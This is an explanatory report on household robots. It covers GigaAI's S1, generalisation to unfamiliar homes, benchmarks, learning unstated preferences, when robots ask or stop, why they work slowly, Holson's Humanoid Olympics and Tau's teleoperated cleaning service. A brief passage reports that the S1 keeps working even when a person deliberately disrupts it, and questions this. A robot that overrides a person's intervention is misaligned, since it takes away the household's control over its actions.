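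One example in the paper shows how a robot could misunderstand a family's request. The robot is told to hang "the item" on the hanger, and the planner, seeing hats and bags, chooses the subtask of picking up the red hat. The speaker may have meant a bag, but the planner can only output a description and a subtask, so it cannot ask. The progress estimate measures progress towards the subtask the planner has chosen, so it could show full completion even if the robot hung up the wrong item.

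梁 reports that Wang Hao, X Square's technology chief, has argued that vision-language-action models in general also lose information between the parts that handle perception, understanding and action, so the part that moves the arm may receive only a blurred summary of the scene. GigaAI's tests partly support this. A version with closely interwoven vision-language and movement networks cleared a desk in 50% of trials and folded a shirt in 30%. When the movement network received only the final output of the vision-language model, the figures fell to 20% and 0%. But a third version, which passed on information from every layer through a separate connection, did no better, so the amount of information passed on does not fully explain the difference.

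Zhu also told Shen and Du that the S1 keeps learning through real-world use, and Ye Yun told China Daily that it gets smarter over time. The papers support a weaker claim. The GigaBrain-0.7 team runs a model, records what happens, has an operator step in at difficult moments to show the right movement, and retrains the model. On four tasks, which included packing a gift box and fitting a bearing, the average success rate rose from 30% to 100%. GigaAI's staff supply the corrections, and the papers do not describe a robot that improves by itself in a family's kitchen.

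GigaAI's founder, Huang Guan, has been more cautious than Zhu. In Yicai Global's *China’s GigaAI Opens General World Model Lab in Beijing* (2026), an article from October, Huang says that world models have not yet had a breakthrough in turning an understanding of the surroundings into actions, and that the next advance will require at least a million hours of action data. GigaBrain-0.7 used less than 4% of that amount. Huang was speaking about world models, which supply only the predictor in GigaBrain-0.7, but a robot needs to predict events such as a mug spilling.

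According to *How Data and Algorithms Enable Embodied Intelligence Scaling*, a post on the technology site besthub.dev, GigaAI planned to release a model called GigaBrain-1 in the third quarter of 2026. There was no sign of it by early December.

### Unfamiliar homes and objects

Zhu's contrast between stage robots and household robots is about generalisation, but a robot could work perfectly in any kitchen and still not know what the people in it want. Messages GigaAI received from would-be participants show how varied those wants are. A working mother with two children and elderly parents wanted more time with the children. The couple aged 75 also hoped for medication reminders and conversation, and the owner of two dogs and two cats faced a constant mess, as China Daily reported. To serve them all, a robot would have to handle homes it has never seen, learn preferences nobody has stated,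 and judge when to ask, stop or refuse. Researchers have made the most measurable progress on handling unfamiliar homes.

*On Bringing Robots Home* (Shafiullah et al., 2023) reports tests of a simple one-armed robot in ten homes in and around New York. The robot attempted 109 tasks, such as opening a door or a drawer, and succeeded 81% of the time on average. For each task, a person first gave about five minutes of demonstrations in that home with a hand-held gripper, and the team then spent about fifteen minutes adapting the model. The tests showed that a robot could quickly learn a short task in a new home, but not that it could do the task without first being taught there.

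Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes models for robots, tried that harder test. For *π0.5* (2025), it ran all its experiments in places absent from the training data. It used mock homes for the measurements and three real homes for the most realistic trials, with chores such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes. Performance in new homes improved as the team added more homes to the training data, and eventually came close to that of a model trained in the test homes. This is the best evidence that variety in the training data can replace the on-site practice the S1 needed for its breakfast demonstration. The model still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer while putting things away.

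Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a successor, π0.7, that also takes into account recent images and a generated picture of the next subgoal. The two companies' designs are therefore converging.

In GigaAI's own tests, robots running GigaBrain-0.7 did much worse in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. Ye and colleagues tested the model on complex tasks without training it specifically for any of them. Where the training data covered the objects and layouts, the H01 succeeded in 58% of trials on average. In unfamiliar set-ups the average fell to 13%, and the robot never succeeded on one of the three tasks. The average for the AgileX arms fell from 63% to 27%, and they also never succeeded on one task. The size of these drops is uncertain because most of the tasks differed between the familiar and unfamiliar tests, and the team usually ran only 10 to 20 trials of each, but there is little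 doubt that unfamiliar set-ups lowered the success rate.

The results are very different when engineers train the model for a particular chore on a particular robot. With this training, the H01 prepared and heated food in 85% of trials, and cleared and washed dishes in every trial. These chores are similar to two of the seven subtasks that GigaAI counted for the S1 in June. A robot can therefore heat chicken wings smoothly in a demonstration and still have a low success rate in a stranger's kitchen.

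GigaAI also trained π0.5 for the same set of chores on the H01, where it averaged 45%, compared with 74% for GigaBrain-0.7. The comparison isn't neutral, because GigaAI chose the tasks, built the robot, and took 44% of the video frames in its real-robot training data from the H01.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a public contest in simulated homes, is more independent. In 2025 it had 50 chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a hot dog. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the paper on the winning entry, reports that people needed 6.6 minutes for the average chore and 14 minutes for the longest ones, and that each entry attempted every chore ten times from varied starting positions. *Openpi Comet* (2025), the paper on another entry, reports that the organisers supplied 200 demonstrations of each chore, more than 1,200 hours in total.

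The organisers define each chore as a list of conditions, for example that the cup is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed, and a robot scores the fraction it meets. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on detecting robots' failures, reports that the winner, which used a modified π0.5, scored 26% overall. In successful runs on four of the chores, the model made an average of 427 decisions, so it had many chances to make a wrong one.

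The winning entry in the BEHAVIOR contest did not have to understand language. Its developers replaced the written instructions for the 50 chores with learned codes, one per chore. This was a sensible way to win a contest with a fixed list of tasks, but people at home will give instructions in words. BEHAVIOR measures whether a robot can carry out a known chore from beginning to end, and the organisers decide beforehand what counts as a good result.

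The 2026 edition doubled the number of chores to 100, half of them new, and supplied about 1,950 hours of demonstrations. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains that it also cut the time allowed from twice to one and a half times the length of the average human demonstration. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the second-placed entry, which used a world-action model, a network that predicts both how the scene will change and how the robot should move. The winning score from 2025 is therefore a year old and is weak evidence of what the best models could do by December 2026.

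| Test | Setting | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafiullah and colleagues | 10 real homes, 109 short tasks | Five minutes of demonstrations per task, in the same home | 81% success |
| Ye and colleagues (2026), H01 | Familiar objects and layouts | No training for the particular task | 58% success |
| Ye and colleagues (2026), H01 | Unfamiliar set-ups | No training for the particular task | 13% success |
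| *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* | 50 simulated chores | 200 demonstrations per chore | 26%, with partial credit |

The 81% from 2023 is the highest figure, but those tasks were much shorter than the others, and a person had shown the robot each one in the same room.

### Preferences that nobody states

Even with better generalisation, a robot could not infer where a particular family wants its keys. No training set contains that preference, because it exists only in that home, and another family with the same table may want its keys somewhere else.

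*TidyBot* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way for a robot to learn such preferences from a few examples. A person might say that yellow shirts go in the drawer, dark purple shirts in the closet and white socks in the drawer. A language model turns these examples into the general rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, and the robot applies the rule to clothes it has not seen before. In a test with 96 written scenarios, the method chose the right place for 91% of new objects. In physical tests, a robot using the method put away 85% of the objects.

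The method works when the person's habits follow a rule that the examples reveal, but often several rules fit the same examples. Suppose a family puts a white mug on the top shelf and a red one on the bottom shelf. They may be sorting by colour, by owner or by how often they use each mug, and these rules can put a new blue mug on different shelves. More examples would narrow the choice, but each one takes up some of the time the robot is supposed to save. Families also change their habits, and their members disagree. If one parent wants drawings on the fridge and the other wants them in a folder, no single rule will satisfy both.

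A robot that stays in one home for months could avoid some of these questions by remembering earlier answers. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (Kwon et al., 2025) tested whether language models could do this in a simulated home. The models first received personal information, such as which cup was someone's favourite or what the person's routine was, and later got orders they could understand only by remembering it. Even GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the test, did 30.5% worse when an order depended on several memories at once, and routines were particularly difficult. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. The experiment also left out most of the physical work, so a real robot could remember the right cup and still fail at the task, for example by dropping it.

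Physical tests of home robots rarely measure preferences. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the right place for the cup is the same for every entrant. In GigaAI's language tests, the order names the colour, the object or the side of the plate, so the robot doesn't have to work out what the person wants. These are reasonable tests of whether a robot follows instructions, but a robot could pass them all and still ignore what each family prefers. The trials that Zhu promised, with families chosen for their variety, would be a better test if GigaAI recorded how often people moved things back after the robot had finished.

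### When to ask, stop or refuse

A robot with incomplete information can ask, but if it asks about every object on the table, it saves the family little work in clearing it. In principle, the robot should ask when the probability of a mistake, multiplied by its severity, outweighs the inconvenience of the question.

If answering a question takes someone ten seconds, the robot should ask only when guessing would probably waste more time than that. With a 20% chance that the spoon ends up in the wrong drawer, and thirty seconds needed to find it, guessing wastes six seconds on average, so the robot should just choose a drawer. For the drawing, even a 2% chance of throwing away something irreplaceable justifies a question. The calculation is easy once the numbers are known, but the robot has to estimate both the chance of a mistake and how bad it would be. How bad it would be depends on how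 the family feels about the drawing, which is another unstated preference.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for a robot to decide when to ask what a person meant. In one example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model lists the possible actions and gives each a confidence score. The researchers had already used many situations in which they knew the right action to set a cut-off that the right action's score would clear in, say, 85% of cases. If only one action scores above the cut-off, the robot goes ahead, and if several do, it asks.

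The method's statistical guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the ones the researchers used to set the cut-off, and a stranger's home may not. An unusual kitchen can therefore make the robot both more likely to choose wrongly and less likely to ask when it should. The method also treats every mistake as equally serious, so a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as a spoon in the wrong drawer.

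A robot also needs to know when to stop, because a plan that was right at the start can go wrong halfway through. *Foresight* trains a detector to find signs of failure in a world model's predictions. For the BEHAVIOR chores, it collected 100 runs of each of four tasks, aiming for equal numbers of successes and failures. A company could do the same for the S1's seven subtasks, but it would be harder to collect examples of everything that can go wrong in a home, such as a cat on the worktop or a tablecloth caught in the gripper.

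To refuse an order, a robot must recognise that it could carry it out but should not. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin et al., 2024) tested language-model agents on 750 tasks in a simulated home, many of them hazardous. The most cautious agent refused only about 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. The figure is out of date because the agents used models from 2024, but it shows that an agent can be competent at household tasks without being cautious.

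Ye Yun told China Daily that the S1 keeps working until it has finished, even when someone deliberately disrupts it, and presented this as a sign of independent decision-making. Such persistence is useful if a child has moved the plate, but it is the wrong response if a parent has taken the plate back because breakfast is not over. The two events may look almost the same to the robot's cameras, and none of the June reports explains how the S1 would tell them apart.

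## Why do home robots work slowly, and when does it matter?

The other criticism in the Global Times headline was that home robots need to work more efficiently. A robot can need about six minutes to handle four books, partly because its arms move slowly. It also stops to compute, misses objects and tries again, stalls when something unexpected happens, and copies the pace of the people who trained it.

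### Where the minutes go

A vision-language-action model controls the arms in chunks, each a short series of movements, and the robot carries out some of one chunk before the model supplies the next. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured the delay on a two-armed robot running π0.5. Computing a chunk took 76 milliseconds, and the local network added 10 to 20. With the usual method, the robot moves for half a second and then stands still until the next chunk arrives, so at these delays it is idle about 15% of the time. A bigger model or a distant server adds to the delay, and another 200 milliseconds would raise the idle share to about 37%.

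These pauses cannot account for most of the slowness seen in homes. In *When to Switch* (2026), a robot whose model took 271 milliseconds per call paused for a total of only 1.71 seconds after the first call. If X Square's robot was idle for 15% of its six minutes with the books, it would still have needed about five minutes without the pauses. The blogger reported a minute or two of processing per simple action, which suggests a different problem, perhaps the poor network connection that Hu mentioned.

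The robot's motors could often move faster. But according to *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), a faster run changes the accelerations and the forces at contact, which can turn a success into a failure. *GEN-1*, the robotics company Generalist's April 2026 announcement of a new model, adds that at higher speed friction behaves differently, camera images blur, and the model has less time to react. Some caution is therefore sensible, especially around breakable things.

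The pace of the demonstrations probably slows home robots more than computing does. A model that learns by imitation copies the demonstrator's speed as well as the movements, and people who steer robots from a distance are slow. Generalist blames the lack of any sense of touch, the delay in the link and the poor view. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) found that robots trained on sped-up demonstrations worked up to three times as fast without doing the task any worse.

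Failed grasps also use up time. Weave, which makes laundry-folding robots, runs some of them in a San Francisco laundromat with models from Physical Intelligence. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that adding Weave's own recordings to the model's early training cut sequences of two or more consecutive missed grasps by 42% per load and halved interventions by remote staff.

A robot can also lose time without missing outright. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that brings a network plug up to its socket, backs off slightly, adjusts and tries again, sometimes several times. They tested four jobs of this kind, each lasting 30 to 120 seconds. The robot most often slowed down or failed in the 5 to 20 seconds that needed the most precision.

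Delays caused by unexpected scenes are harder to measure. A chair in the way or a drawer that sticks may make the robot wait, choose a new plan or repeat a movement that has already failed. These delays vary from home to home, and the papers on speed do not report them separately.

### Why cloth and full cups are difficult

Unlike a plate, a shirt changes shape every time a robot handles it. Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* quotes David Held, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who says the fabric itself is less of a problem than the number of ways it can crumple and the variety of clothes. The robot has to find a collar or sleeve that may be hidden in the crumpled cloth, and judge how heavy and stretchy the garment is, since jeans need more force than a thin blouse. People can guess this by looking, but a robot often has to handle the cloth first.

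In one common method, the robot chooses a point on the cloth, a destination and a path before it starts to move. If the cloth slips or bunches up, the robot keeps to the same path. A 2024 study compared this with AdaFold, which checks the cloth during the fold and corrects the path. The researchers scored the overlap between the two halves of a rectangular cloth, with 1 for a perfect fold. The fixed path scored 0.41 and AdaFold 0.83. If the whole error were a sideways shift, a score of 0.41 would put the halves of a towel 60 centimetres wide about 25 centimetres out of line, and a score of 0.83 would put them between 5 and 6 centimetres out. The correction improves the fold, but the robot has to keep looking at the cloth as it works, which is a reason to move slowly.

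A full cup limits how quickly the robot can speed up or stop. When a cup accelerates sideways, the surface of the drink tilts, with a slope equal to the cup's acceleration divided by gravitational acceleration (about 9.8 metres per second squared). In a mug 8 centimetres across, filled to 1 centimetre below the rim, the drink reaches the rim when the slope is one in four, at an acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared. A sudden start also makes the drink slosh, which can roughly double its rise, so the safe limit is closer to half that. A robot that pauses between chunks starts and stops repeatedly, and each jolt can set the drink moving again.

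Gripping is also difficult. Too little force lets the mug slip, too much crushes a paper cup, and the right amount depends on how full the cup is. A person can feel the cup's weight and notice when it starts to slip. Many robots have only cameras and a simple gripper, so lifting slowly partly makes up for the missing sense of touch.

### Counting speed and success together

A stopwatch alone can make a careless robot look good. Throughput, the number of tasks finished correctly per hour, takes failures into account:

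throughput = success rate × 60 ÷ minutes per attempt

A robot that takes four minutes to fold a shirt and succeeds 90% of the time would fold 13.5 shirts an hour, while one that takes three minutes and succeeds 60% of the time would fold 12. The S1's meal took just under eight minutes, a rate of at least 7.5 attempts an hour, but the robot's throughput is unknown because nobody has published how often the attempt succeeds.

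The formula counts a failure only as lost time. This is reasonable for a badly folded shirt, which can go back in the basket, but not for a dropped bowl. Researchers also define throughput differently. Xu and colleagues count successes per ten minutes, while Black and colleagues divide the share of the task completed by the time taken. Improvements within one paper are therefore more informative than comparisons between papers.

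### How errors compound in a long task

If a chore has *n* steps that each succeed independently with probability *p*, and the robot never retries, the whole chore succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A ten-step chore therefore succeeds about 90% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, as the table shows, but only about 35% of the time when each step is 90% reliable.

Retries change the result greatly. The third column of figures below assumes that the robot detects every failed step and retries it once. The middle column assumes that it detects only half of them.

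| Success per step | Ten steps, no retries | One retry, half of failures noticed | One retry, all failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 90% | 35% | 57% | 90% |

If a robot succeeds at each step 90% of the time, allowing a second try at each failed step raises its chance of completing a ten-step task from 35% to 90%, with only about 10% more attempts at each step it reaches. Some of the slowness that annoys people watching a robot therefore comes from retries that help it finish the job. Retrying helps only when the failed step can be repeated, which is not the case if the robot has broken a glass.

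Real steps are not independent either. The way a robot finishes one step can affect the next, as in the *MoMaStage* example of a plate set down too close to a wall. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* cites another study that found the same problem when π0.5's skills were chained together in the BEHAVIOR chores. Some homes are also harder than others at every step. Suppose that half of all kitchens allow 99% success per step and the other half only 81%. The average per step is still 90%, but the robot completes a ten-step chore about 90% of the time in the easy kitchens and 12% in the hard ones. A company could truthfully advertise an average completion rate of 51%, even though the rate is far from that in both kinds of kitchen.

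*Robocasa-Mem* (2026) includes a simulated task in which the robot twice has to pick something up, put it down and have it end up in the correct place. π0.5 got through the first of these six stages in 92% of runs, the second in 80%, and the remaining four in 38%, 34%, 26% and 12%. Once a run had reached a given stage, π0.5 passed each pick-up and put-down at least 76% of the time, but each check for the correct place less than half of the time. In this task, putting things in the wrong place caused more failures than clumsy handling, which connects the complaint about efficiency to the one about understanding.

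Results on physical robots are no better. *MobiAgent* (2026) tested a household job that involved opening a door, collecting and throwing away bottles, and cleaning a table. The basic π0.5 model never completed the job. After a round of the paper's self-improvement method, it succeeded in 20% of trials.

### When a slow robot still saves time

The benefit to a household depends on how much of its own time the robot frees:

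time saved = the person's own time for the chore − time spent supervising − (chance of failure × time to put it right)

The formula does not include the robot's working time, which matters only if someone has to watch the robot or wait for the result. The figures below are invented and describe a table that a person could clear in ten minutes.

| Invented case, all times in minutes | Robot's time | Person's own time | Supervision | Failure cost | Time saved |
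|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow robot, left alone | 40 | 10 | 1 | 20% × 10 = 2 | 7 |
| Slow robot, watched throughout | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20% × 10 = 2 | −32 |
| Robot as fast as a person, watched throughout | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20% × 10 = 2 | −2 |
| Slow and unreliable robot, left alone | 40 | 10 | 1 | 60% × 20 = 12 | −3 |

The slow robot saves the family seven minutes if it works while they are out, but loses them half an hour if somebody has to stand beside it. Making it four times as fast does not solve this, because a watched robot saves time only if it is faster than the person by enough to make up for its failures. Removing the need to watch it saves much more time than doubling its speed. Reliability also matters more than speed in the last case, where an unattended robot creates more work than it completes.

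Failures that take a long time to fix can outweigh many successes. With one minute of supervision and a 20% chance of failure, the slow robot stops saving time once the average failure takes 45 minutes to fix. Moving a spoon to the right drawer takes far less time than that, but dealing with coffee spilled on a laptop takes much longer.

Slowness itself matters when a chore has a deadline. Breakfast has to be ready before school, and hot food cools while the robot fetches the bread, but the towels can take all afternoon. Slowness can also matter when there is a lot of work. At ten minutes each, the pace in one of the Global Times complaints, twenty garments would take more than three of the S1's claimed eight hours on a charge. A slow robot also gets in the way for longer in a small kitchen.

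The formula leaves out people's physical abilities and preferences. An older person who cannot reach the floor may value a slow robot even if watching it takes longer than doing the chore once took them. Other people may prefer supervising a robot to scrubbing.

### What has made robots faster

The pauses between chunks were the easiest to remove. Black and colleagues had the model compute the next chunk while the robot carried out the current one. Their method keeps the movements the robot will make before the new chunk is ready unchanged, then fills in the rest so that the two chunks join smoothly. The same motion ran 20% faster, and adding 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow the robot's progress. The robot also needed fewer retries because it made fewer mistakes, so it finished tasks sooner even when the researchers excluded the older method's pauses from its time. *When to Switch*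 removed the pauses after the first model call by having the robot follow longer chunks, even though each call took longer. But *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) cautions that removing pauses guarantees only a faster run, and the robot may still fail.

Changing the pace of the demonstrations has a larger effect. *DemoSpeedup* trains a model on the original recordings and uses it to find the moments when many different movements would work, such as carrying a cup through empty air. It speeds these up more than the moments that need precision. Some of the faster robots also succeeded more often, because a shorter run contains fewer decisions. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) sets the pace of each phase of a task from recordings of people doing the same task by hand. *SAIL* (2025) adjusts the speed as the robot works, slowing down for complicated movements. It reached up to 3.2 times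 the demonstration speed on physical robots and four times in simulation.

Practice can make a robot both faster and more reliable. Physical Intelligence says that training on demonstrations alone easily gets a robot to succeed half of the time, but that succeeding every time at a person's pace is very hard. The company addresses this with reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts, which *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes.

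The robot first attempts the task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain before the robot succeeds. Each step takes one point off the score and a failed attempt takes off many more, so a slow success scores lower than a fast one. The researchers use these predictions to label each recorded movement as better or worse than expected. The main model trains on all the labelled movements, and when the robot is in use, the model receives the "better" label as part of its instructions.

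Practice more than doubled throughput for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations. Most of the gain in laundry must have come from speed. If failures fell from 40% to 20%, for example, successes would rise by only a third, so the robot would also have to work at least 1.5 times as fast to double its throughput. For T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose by 50% over two rounds of practice. The second round mainly improved speed because the success rate was already above 90%. For cardboard boxes, throughput fell in the first round but ended at double its starting level.

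Amin and colleagues allowed 200 seconds for a T-shirt and 500 for a button-up shirt, so a robot that took more than ten minutes per garment would have failed both tests. A success rate above 90% within 200 seconds means at least 16 T-shirts an hour, not counting time spent resetting between attempts.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to the hardest few seconds of a task. After between 15 minutes and 5 hours of practice, the robot did that part up to three times as fast, and its success at driving in a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. Half of its network plug insertions were faster than every demonstration by an expert operator. It had learned to press and wiggle the plug, which none of the demonstrators had done. The whole task speeds up less. If a two-minute task includes a 20-second insertion, tripling the speed of the insertion saves about 13 seconds.

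π0.7 shows that one general model can keep the gains of several specialised ones. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, labelled each training recording with its length, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. In use, they ask the model for top quality, no mistakes and a running time close to that of the fastest 15% of recordings. The model matched the specialists that had practised a single task, and beat their throughput for varied laundry and boxes. Leaving out the labels hurt throughput more than it hurt the success rate, so telling the model how fast to work evidently helped.

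The largest drop in a published task time comes from GEN-1. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for the company's previous model and for an early Physical Intelligence model on identical boxes. Average success across the company's tests rose from 64% to 99%. The box timing runs from when the robot touches the box to fold it until the fold is complete, and excludes fetching the box and putting it away.

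| Source | Task | Improvement | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | The same arm motion | 20% faster | Two-armed test robot |
| Amin and colleagues | T-shirts and shorts | 50% more per hour | Fixed two-armed station |
| Amin and colleagues | Varied laundry, espresso | More than twice as many per hour | Fixed two-armed station |
| Xu and colleagues | Hardest part of precise assembly | Up to three times as fast | Reset to the same stage each time |
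| Generalist | Folding a box | About 34 to 12.1 seconds | One task, repeated |
| Generalist | Packing a phone | About 43 to 15.5 seconds | One task, repeated |

### Homes or fixed stations?

None of the before-and-after figures in the table comes from someone's home. The closest evidence is from Amin and colleagues, whose model folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. This is a good sign for reliability, but the paper doesn't report throughput in that home, and folding at one table is easier than collecting clothes from around a flat. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, but they measured how well it followed instructions, not how fast it worked. Black and colleagues used a mobile robot for two tasks that more closely resemble housework, making a bed and moving dishes to a sink.

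A robot at a fixed station doesn't lose time driving to the work, looking for a cupboard or switching to another chore halfway through. Huang Quanzhou of the Innovation Center made a similar point about the Wuhan trials in The Star's *Robot housekeepers set to enter China homes in trial* (2026), contrasting the fragmented tasks and many interruptions of a home with the fixed workflows of industry. Faster arms help less in a home. If a ten-minute chore includes four minutes of driving and searching, tripling the speed of the rest only cuts the total to six minutes.

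Learning from practice is also harder to arrange in a home. For T-shirts, each round of practice took 300 attempts on four robots, and people had to judge the results and reset the scene. A family that washed ten suitable garments a day would take a month to provide enough attempts for one round. GigaAI's hundred robots could collect that many in a day, and the variety of homes would help, but someone would still have to judge each fold and shake out the shirt for another try.

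## How do home robots perform elsewhere?

Very few humanoids have ever worked in a private home, so there is little to compare the S1 with. KrASIA, a business news site, cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped about 18,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that less than 0.8% of them, or fewer than 145, went to private homes. If GigaAI's first hundred robots are all in occupied flats, which nobody outside the company has confirmed, they equal at least two-thirds of the number shipped to homes worldwide in 2025.

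The number of humanoids in homes may soon rise without any of them doing housework. KrASIA also reports that by the end of June UBTECH had more than 13,000 orders for the U1, a lifelike companion robot that costs between 119,800 and 990,000 yuan. UBTECH advertises the robot's facial expressions and its response to hugs. Most of the evidence on chores comes from a public challenge, some small cleaning services and a few people who let a robot into their homes.

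### Holson's Humanoid Olympic Games

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson challenged robot makers to have their robots complete 15 everyday tasks. The tasks fell into five groups (doors, laundry, simple tools, fingertip work and wet jobs), each with a bronze, a silver and a gold medal. To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot doing the task on its own. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken to demonstrate it. The team needed only one successful take and could film it in a laboratory.

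Holson picked tasks that robots trained by imitation were not expected to manage. Holson estimated that teleoperation gave the operator almost no sense of force or touch, little control over individual fingers, and a precision of one to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding a towel, but turning a key or spreading peanut butter seemed to require more. Holson expected it to be at least a year before robots could do the hardest tasks, and three to ten years for one of them, hanging up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out.

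Robots completed nearly all the tasks within three months. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October, when its robot opened a door with a round knob and went through in 18 seconds. Sunday, the maker of Memo, completed the task of rolling up matched socks. Physical Intelligence did most of the rest. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes giving a model based on π0.6 extra training for each task, usually with less than nine hours of recordings. The company's robots went through a self-closing door, used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, cleaned a window, turned a sock inside out, folded an inside-out T-shirt, used a dog-poop bag, scrubbed a greasy pan, wiped a counter and washed peanut butter off their own grippers. When the team gave the same extra training to a standard vision-language model with no earlier training on robots, it completed none of the tasks.

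Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview with Holson, credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. The company's own account supports ten. It does not count an orange that the robot peeled with a tool, because the rules forbade tools. When Holson announced a second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, four tasks were still unclaimed: a self-closing push door, the dress shirt, the orange without a tool, and a stricter version of the key task. Physical Intelligence's robot had picked the key up from a table, but Holson wanted to drop the keyring into the robot's hand and have it unlock the door with that hand alone. The company's robot could not do the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve.

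Physical Intelligence ran these tests itself, but it published how often the robots failed. The average success rate was 52%, and the average attempt completed 72% of the task. The team had not tried to maximize reliability. At a 52% success rate, a team filming five attempts has about a 97% chance of recording at least one success, even though a single request for a sandwich has little better than an even chance of working. For some tasks, the robot was fixed in place. The company does not expect wheels to make those tasks harder, which is probably right once the robot is at the counter, but in a home it would first have to get there and find the bread.

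The results led Holson to shorten the forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six, according to the interview. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints a comment in which Holson admits to having been wrong about the need for force feedback and many-fingered hands, because the robots managed with cameras and pincers. But Holson also warns that the same robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data. GigaAI's own tests in unfamiliar set-ups support this warning. Holson compares home robots to self-driving cars, noting that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024.

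A robot's success can also depend on the exact wording of an order. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain* reports an early experiment in which Physical Intelligence's newer model succeeded with an air fryer only 5% of the time. After the team spent about half an hour refining how they explained the task, it succeeded 95% of the time. Sergey Levine, a co-founder, said that telling the model to make toast was not enough, and that a person had to walk it through the job. "Prepare breakfast", the order in the Global Times report, is just as short, and a customer is unlikely to spend half an hour finding the right words for each appliance.

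Holson's second round is closer to real housework. Some readers had complained that robots in the first round waved a sponge around without cleaning much, so one new task is to wipe up a ketchup spill and leave no residue. In another, the robot has to pull the rubbish bag from the bin, carry it through a door, down some steps and through a gate, and then pull the outdoor bin to the kerb. Holson thinks robots now have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer".

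### The cleaning service in San Francisco

Tau Robotics, a start-up in San Francisco, sends humanoids into strangers' homes, but a person controls them. It opened its cleaning service to the public in late July 2026. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) gave the price as $30 an hour for selected applicants, and CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) described a pilot open to 1,000 households. However, Tau had only eight humanoids and used most of them for development, according to local television station KTVU's August report, *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*.

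Tau's robots vacuum, wipe surfaces, scrub toilets, clear clutter and take out rubbish. According to Tau's website, as quoted by KTVU, one trained operator controls the robot during the visit and watches live video from cameras on its head and wrists. Chief executive Alex Koch said the operator and AI share control. humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* reports Koch's view that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid. By November, co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl was saying that the robot could vacuum and mop without human help. Tau has not published what share of a visit its robots do alone.

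The most informative test was by an MIT Technology Review reporter who booked a cleaning without at first identifying as a journalist, so Tau had no reason to prepare specially. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises both visits. On the first, the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the operator's equipment, and Tau waived the charge. The second went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow.

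Customers may forgive this more easily than reviewers do. Min's *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) quotes Tammie Siew, who found the robot's stumbling "almost" endearing and was happy to read or work while it cleaned the toilet. She could not have gone out, however, because Tau requires an adult to stay home for the full visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*.

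By early September Tau had cleaned more than 50 apartments and condominiums, Min reports, and by early November it had completed a couple of hundred cleanings. These probably covered fewer homes than that, because some customers book weekly. By November Tau had also raised its prices to $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit.

This service separates the two shortcomings in the Global Times headline more clearly than laboratory tests do. Tau's remote operators know what a dripping tap is and which things on a table are rubbish, so the robot does not have to understand the household. Tau admits that the robot is still slower than a human cleaner, so a robot with perfect understanding might also be inefficient. The comparison is not exact, because remote control itself slows the work. Tau's robots also cannot climb stairs, which better language models alone would not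 fix.

Tau also uses the visits to collect training data, as GigaAI plans to do in its family trials. GigaAI promised to ask for consent, whereas Tau's customers cannot refuse the recording. They can have the footage deleted afterwards, but Tau told customers that it could not remove a visit's data from a model it had already trained.

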